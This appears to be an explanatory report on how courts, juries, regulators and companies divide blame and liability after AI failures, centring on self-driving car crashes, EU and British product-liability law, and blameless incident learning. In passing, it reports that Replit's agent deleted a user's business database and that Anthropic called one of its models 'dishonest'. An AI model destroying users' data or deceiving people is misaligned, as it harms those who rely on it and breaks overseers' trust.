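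The larger figure depends on the moral premise that a company should answer for everything its AI does, much as an employer answers for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues describe that view without fully endorsing it. The smaller figure is therefore better evidence that people shift blame from a machine to the people around it. Even that figure may be somewhat high, because some participants may simply have had second thoughts, and no group repeated the task with the AI still on the list to measure how often that happens.

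Leakage can cost a victim a lot of money. If the user is broke and each defendant owes only its own share of the $100,000 loss, the victim collects $55,000 from the company under A's division and $30,000 under C's.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect the whole award, minus the victim's own share of the fault, from either defendant. Under C's division, the company would owe $75,000, which is still less than the $90,000 it would owe under A's, because the award is reduced by the blame that moved to the victim. The rule would not help at all in 23 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, because only the victim gained blame in those answers.

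Under the proposal, a small company with a minor share of the fault could have to pay for nearly everything, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. So could a careless user with assets such as a house.

### Would jurors bend the facts?

Another worry about joint and several liability is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the third round of the experiment, participants learned how the law would turn their fault percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the result as they typed. Some learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who is at least half at fault.

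Participants who had learned a threshold rule moved a share across the threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, and nine of those moves helped the victim. Participants who had learned only gradual rules crossed the same thresholds in 3 of 131 answers. Pooling all the rules, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that a threshold made an outcome favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6.

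Participants who crossed a threshold and explained why cited the facts, not the money. One raised the company's share from 10 percent to 51, the figure that would make it liable for the user's share as well. This participant assumed that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story. Another lowered a victim's share from 50 percent to 49 and gave almost the same reasons as before.

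Joint and several liability alone had an estimated effect of 0.6 points, with a range from a decrease of 6.4 to an increase of 7.5. One can reasonably infer that most jurors would not abuse the rule, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Participants also did not know which defendants could afford to pay.

Real verdicts give some reason for caution about the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who compared juries in states that deny compensation to victims more than half at fault with juries in states that only reduce it. Juries in the states that deny compensation were less likely to put a victim's share of the fault above half. Their cases may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that jurors were avoiding the cutoff. But a juror who has heard an injured person testify may want to help more than a participant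 reading a paragraph at home.

These experiments are better evidence of people's initial judgments than of jury verdicts, because trials differ from them in ways that could push the result in either direction. Lawyers challenge each other's account of what the company knew, the judge excludes some evidence, and jurors have to persuade one another. Nguyen's participants worked alone, with facts the researchers had already settled. The *Benavides* jury heard experts disagree about warnings, lockouts and the design of other cars, which is more than a one-paragraph scenario can cover.

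### Changing the description

Some experiments come closer to testing labels because they change how the story describes whoever made the mistake. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review of research on trust, summarises two such results. When a service robot made a mistake that cost customers money, people blamed it less than they would have blamed a human employee and thought the company should bear more of the responsibility. When an algorithm discriminated against people, participants were less outraged than when a person did, and less inclined to blame the company, although they did think less of it. The review suggests that people see algorithms as lacking prejudiced motives. An employer accused of discrimination could therefore reduce the blame it receives by saying that an algorithm made the decision, but a restaurant whose robot overcharged customers probably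 could not.

Describing an AI as having a mind may draw blame to it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, a 2024 study, reports that people who perceive more of a mind in an AI blame it more. It adds that an AI is easy to blame because the accuser runs little risk of wronging an innocent person. If perceiving a mind does increase blame, calling a model "dishonest", as Anthropic did, could shift some blame away from its developer. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link. The fault participants assigned to the AI in a story had correlations of about 0.1 with how much planning or feeling they saw in the everyday AI products they used themselves. Participants weren't rating the AI in the story on those traits, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

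An agent's rank may also affect blame. The title of *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* states its main result. The paper also describes an earlier experiment about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist but endanger a child. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but they blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. Other changes in presentation seem to have no effect. In a 2023 study, *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people held a driving assistant about as responsible when it spoke its advice as when it vibrated the steering wheel.

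These experiments provide little evidence about the labels companies actually use, because they varied what the machine was or how it behaved, not what the company called the product or the failure. They do not show whether the word "beta" or the name "Autopilot" changes how people divide blame after a crash, or whether Meta gained anything by saying "technical error" instead of "human error". They also do not compare an apology that blames an algorithm with one that blames the staff who released it. The discrimination finding suggests that blaming the algorithm could work, but the service robot finding suggests that it could backfire.

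### What companies say after real incidents

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked for patterns of blame in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. They sorted 962 incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. They then read the reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

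The editors meant "response" to cover public statements by the developer or deployer, but only five of the 163 tagged reports fitted that definition. The others recorded reactions from victims, lawmakers and other outsiders, or comments companies made when journalists or regulators asked. In those comments, companies often blamed somebody else. After *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by fake, AI-generated authors, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles. The developer of a sepsis-prediction system that made far more errors than advertised said hospitals could adjust the model themselves.

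The official statements came after failures that would have been hard to deny, such as a security robot's collision with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from them but did not explain what they had learned. Of Tay, Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote that Twitter was the "logical place" to engage with a massive group of users. Richards and colleagues object that he combined two claims. Most people accept that a developer should test a product on gradually larger groups of users, but it does not follow that the next group should be enormous.

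The experiment label has also worked against the company using it. The database includes 41 Tesla crashes, and Richards and colleagues noticed that Tesla faced more criticism when its cars hit emergency vehicles. After one struck a parked police car in California, a journalist asked why Tesla could sell "a system it admits is a beta and not a fully-tested product." Tesla had used the same word in its defence after Joshua Brown's death. One article is only anecdotal evidence, but researchers could test whether the word "beta" changes whom readers blame by giving them the same crash with and without it, and with either the driver or a police officer injured.

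Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. One organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of the 48 with a tagged response. That difference amounts to about six incidents and could be due to chance. Nobody knew who had built or deployed the system in 9.4 percent of all incidents and 29 percent of those with responses, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

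Most of the incidents with unknown makers involved deepfakes, and people responded by demanding action, but no one admitted fault. When fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and lawmakers proposed new offences. People focused on punishing whoever had made and shared the images, and largely overlooked the social media companies that let people post deepfakes anonymously.

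These percentages describe the database, not AI failures in general. The database relies on news reports, almost all in English, and a few editors submitted many of them. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so a missing tag doesn't mean a company said nothing.

Richards and colleagues found responses to only seven incidents in which a company's own system had harmed its users. In three, the authorities held the company to account, partly by using existing trade and data laws. In the other four, companies mostly offered a statement or switched off a feature for a while. Microsoft answered the harm Tay did to users with a blog post, but opened an official inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations have more power to demand an answer, though two incidents are too few to establish that.

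## Rules that assign responsibility before anything fails

In some of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, authorities could hold a company accountable because a trade or data law already gave them the power. Other laws go further and settle in advance who compensates a victim, who has to hand over evidence and whom prosecutors can charge, so a company gains less from how it labels a failure. California's robotaxi permits and the US crash-reporting order, which led to Cruise's penalties, settle some of these questions. Britain and the European Union have written fuller rules, but these are so new that courts have had little chance to apply them.

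### One injured pedestrian under three sets of rules

Suppose a company is testing a self-driving car on city streets, with an employee at the wheel to take over if needed. The software fails to recognise a woman crossing the road, and the car breaks her hip. Her lost wages and medical costs come to 100,000 pounds or euros, depending on the country. She had stepped out without looking, and a court would put 20 percent of the fault on her. The company's files record two earlier near misses of the same kind.

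Under negligence law, she has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. If the safety driver was looking at a phone, that is fairly easy to prove. English law also makes employers liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so the company owes her £80,000 even if everyone agrees it was "operator error". A carmaker would owe her nothing on that ground if a customer, rather than an employee, had been at the wheel.

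The pedestrian's task is much harder if the driver was watching the road and had no time to react, because she then has to show that the company was careless in building or testing the software. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, explain why this is difficult. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a developer can reply that nobody can predict everything that complex software will do. They argue that a developer still controls how thoroughly it tests a system and how clearly it explains the system's limits, so a court can look for fault in the testing and the explanations. After the crash that killed Joshua Brown, for example, a court could have asked whether Tesla had tested its sensors on white objects lit from behind. To make a similar argument, the pedestrian would need the near-miss records, which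 the company holds.

Under strict product liability, a person injured by a car must prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the company was careless. The company then pays unless it can prove one of a few defences.

Britain offers a quicker route to compensation, but only for finished cars. Under Part 1 (*Automated vehicles*) of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the insurer generally cannot use the wording of its policy to avoid paying. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the carmaker, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*.

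The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", then has general responsibility for keeping the car up to that standard. The person in the driver's seat commits no offence because of how the car drives itself, but this immunity ends if the car has asked them to take over and the time allowed has run out. These provisions were not yet in force in 2025, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (2025).

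The woman in the example would get none of this protection, because an employee was supposed to be watching the road. Under the 2024 Act, a car is not travelling autonomously while somebody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately if needed. The insurance rule, as *Automated vehicles* described it in 2022, applies only to vehicles on a government list, which would not normally include a prototype. People hurt during tests therefore cannot make the easiest claim, although the cars are presumably more dangerous at that stage.

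| Rule | Who pays her | What she has to prove | What changes because the car was on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company, as employer or developer | That somebody was careless and this caused her injury | She can argue that testing among the public calls for extra care |
| Strict product liability | The manufacturer | A defect, an injury and a link between them | The company may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, or that the car was not yet in service |
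| British insurance rule | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | The rule does not cover her |

If she wins, she receives 80,000 under any of these rules, since each can reduce the payment for her own fault. The rules differ in how much she has to prove.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies put on the EU market or into service after December 8, 2026. It takes effect through national laws, which member states had to have ready by December 9. Less than four months before that deadline, Baird (2026) counted three countries that had finished and twelve with draft laws. The three were Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025).

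The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It applies to a free beta if a company supplies it in the course of business, but not to open-source software shared non-commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including a user's "lack of concentration". For example, a carmaker could not defend a defective car by pointing to warnings in an owner's manual that it knew drivers were ignoring.

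The directive also addresses the pedestrian's main difficulty, which is that the company holds the evidence:

- **Disclosure.** If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumed defects.** The court presumes a defect if the company does not comply, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
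- **Complex technology.** If she faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its link to her injury, she has to show only that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. But if it withholds the near-miss records, it will have to prove that the car was safe.

"Operator error" is also a much weaker defence, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If that rule had applied in *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation, not just its one-third share, though it might have recovered some from the driver. A company cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability either, a practice Nissenbaum criticised in 1996. It can still argue that the victim was careless, so it has more reason to blame the pedestrian than the safety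 driver.

Many people in the earlier cases would gain nothing from the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. A user whom Instagram wrongly banned would have no claim for the ban itself, and Jason Lemkin would have none for the business database that Replit's agent deleted.

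### When nobody could have known

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces the defence to thalidomide, a drug that a German company sold from 1957 without clinical trials. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations. European lawmakers later disagreed about whether manufacturers should be liable for undiscoverable defects. The 1985 product liability directive allowed the defence but let each country remove it.

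The defence gives legal force to calling a failure an experiment. A company might offer reporters the excuse that it could have found a fault only by putting the car on the road. If it proves in court that the fault was undiscoverable, it owes the victim nothing under the directive. The defence is most plausible for the most experimental products, because the dangers of new technology are the least understood.

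The test is stricter than it sounds because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the company knew. Suppose a fault appears on average once in two million miles, and the company's test cars have driven 100,000. The cars had only about a 5 percent chance of encountering it, so the engineers may truthfully say they had never seen it. But if a good simulator could reproduce the fault, six million simulated miles would have had a 95 percent chance of revealing it, and the company could hardly call it undiscoverable. Uber would have been unlikely to succeed with this defence in Tempe, where its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers.

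Knowledge gained after release also counts, as long as the company can still update the software. Once one person's injury has revealed a new kind of fault, the next person hurt by it should therefore have a strong claim, although the first may have none.

Izquierdo Grau, writing about the Commission's 2022 proposal, argued that lawmakers should drop the defence for AI or that courts should interpret it very narrowly, because otherwise a manufacturer could build an unpredictable product and then argue in its defence that nobody had predicted what it did. One argument for keeping the defence is that a company cannot prevent a danger nobody knows exists, and may struggle to insure against it. Lawmakers kept it, but added in the preamble to the EU law that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to reconcile the defence with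 that statement. They could reason that the manufacturer knew the car might do something nobody had planned, even if it did not know what. Countries may also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it in the public interest for particular products, which could include cars on test.

A company testing its own prototype might also argue that it had not yet sold the car or put it into service. The European Union defines putting into service as a product's first use in the course of a commercial activity, and it treats a firm that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. Driving a prototype around a city to build a business looks like commercial activity, but a court would have to decide whether it is.

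### Permission to test under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with experiments more directly. It provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. If the company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, regulators cannot fine it for breaking the Act during the test, but it remains liable to compensate other people for any harm it causes them.

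Companies can also test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that ranks emergency patients, so the invented hospital trial, in which a man died in the waiting room, would need to meet several conditions:

- A regulator approves the testing plan. In some countries its silence for 30 days counts as approval.
- The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of the same length.
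- Participants give informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and staff can reverse or disregard what the software recommends.
- The company reports serious incidents and suspends or ends the test if it cannot deal with them immediately.
- The company is liable under ordinary law for harm caused during the test.

Because the man had not agreed to take part, his family could point to a breach without showing that anyone programmed the software carelessly. But the consent rule covers participants, and a passer-by like Elaine Herzberg does not clearly count as one. The Act also leaves cars mostly to the EU's vehicle-safety laws.

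The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that banned nudification apps, gave member states until August 2027, a year longer than before, to set up their sandboxes. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems such as triage software to December 2, 2027. Until then, protection from fines for breaching those duties is of little use to a company.

### What an experimenter owes the public

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposes 16 broader conditions for any experiment on society, based on four principles of medical ethics. Uber's test in Tempe is a useful comparison, partly because Macrae analysed 48 reports and other documents about it in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022).

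| Principle | Some of van de Poel's conditions | A typical drug trial | Uber in Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn; contained risks; gradual expansion; readiness to stop | Laboratory tests, then small groups; independent experts can recommend stopping | One operator instead of two; staff could not halt testing over a safety concern |
| Doing good | Likely benefit to society; clear responsibilities | An ethics committee weighs benefits against risks | A plausible long-term benefit; no safety division |
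| Respecting autonomy | Informed subjects; democratic approval; a chance to influence the experiment or leave it | Each volunteer consents and can leave | The state welcomed Uber; other road users had no practical way to opt out |
| Justice | Protection for vulnerable people; fair sharing of risks and benefits; compensation | Extra protection for children; often insurance for injuries | A private settlement after the death |

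The greatest difference from medicine is consent. A city cannot get consent from every pedestrian, so van de Poel relies on public information, approval by a democratically legitimate body and giving people some say in how the experiment runs. Medicine also makes exceptions, for example in research on unconscious emergency patients. But a permit allows an experiment to include people who would have refused, so compensation is more important for them than for volunteers.

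These conditions support the argument that a developer who calls a failure an experiment should accept an experimenter's duties. People forgive a medical researcher for an unforeseen injury largely because the researcher took steps beforehand, such as obtaining consent, starting small and giving someone else the authority to stop the trial. A company that skipped those steps has not earned the same forgiveness.

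Companies can change the label, as Tesla did when its lawyers called Autopilot "state-of-the-art", so an experimenter's duties would have to depend on the facts, such as whether a developer was still learning about serious dangers by exposing people to them. Another objection is that delay can also lead to deaths. If a better car would save 1,000 lives a year, holding it back for six months would mean about 500 more deaths. That is a good reason to keep approvals quick, but many of an experimenter's duties cause little delay. Uber, for example, was back on the road in nine months with a second operator and better monitoring.

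In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes all special rules for new technologies. He argues that they suppress experiments and protect large companies, which can influence the rules, and that the general law of injury, contract and fraud is already adequate. Permits and testing plans probably do burden a start-up more than Google. But general law develops only when a court decides a case, and Herzberg's family settled. The Product Liability Directive avoids part of Dickinson's criticism because it applies the same rules to a self-driving car and an exploding bottle.

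### Learning without blame

Punishing mistakes can also make people hide them. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own errors to NASA in confidence. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. In 2001, Denmark began protecting people who report errors, and reports from its air traffic controllers then rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. This is good evidence that people report more when they do not expect punishment, but it does not show that flying became safer.

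European aviation law uses the term "just culture" for a system that does not punish staff for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. By that standard, the engineer who recorded the triage software's bad rankings would deserve protection, but Rafaela Vasquez probably would not, because she broke a clear rule against using a phone.

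Macrae's analysis of the Uber crash shows that investigators who stop at such a violation can miss other sources of risk. He groups the sources of risk in the crash into five kinds: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural. For instance, Uber could put new software on public roads before the software had passed a defined set of track tests. Macrae also cites a police calculation that Herzberg would have cleared the car if she had walked another 2.1 feet. Uber could then have learned much the same lesson from a near miss, if somebody had reported it and managers had listened.

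In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from older disasters to AI. The title combines AUC, a common score for how well a model classifies things, with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book attacking the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers. They recommend investigating failures mainly to improve the system, not to punish individuals, but also want organisations to make clear who is accountable for each decision. They criticise AI companies for shipping "betas" as infrastructure and shifting responsibility to users and operators.

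Companies can misuse the case for learning without blame. A hospital can reasonably tell a nurse that it wants to learn from a failure rather than assign blame, but the same statement is self-serving when a company makes it to a regulator that may fine it. The aviation schemes protect people who might otherwise stay silent out of fear, whereas a company may stay silent because the truth would cost it money. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model and collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. Immunity for individual staff would not have removed the bank's financial reasons for ignoring the result.

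Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is meant to help investigators learn from incidents without letting companies hide safety information. It provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised cars, and under section 61, establishing blame or liability is "no part" of their purpose. A company, including one still seeking authorisation, commits a crime if it gives the government misleading safety information or withholds information it has to provide, unless it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if someone dies or suffers serious injury in the kind of incident the information would have warned about. A senior manager who consented to the basic offence is also guilty. In the Cruise case, by contrast, prosecutors announced no charge against any individual.

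Inspectors cannot control how other people use their findings, as the response to the NTSB's report on Tempe showed. The insurance rule relieves some of the pressure to find a culprit, because the insurer can pay a victim before anyone establishes fault. Crootof's proposal to compensate people harmed by accidents in war rests on the same idea. Extending the insurance rule to cars being tested would also protect pedestrians they injure, and the insurer could still try to recover the money from the company.
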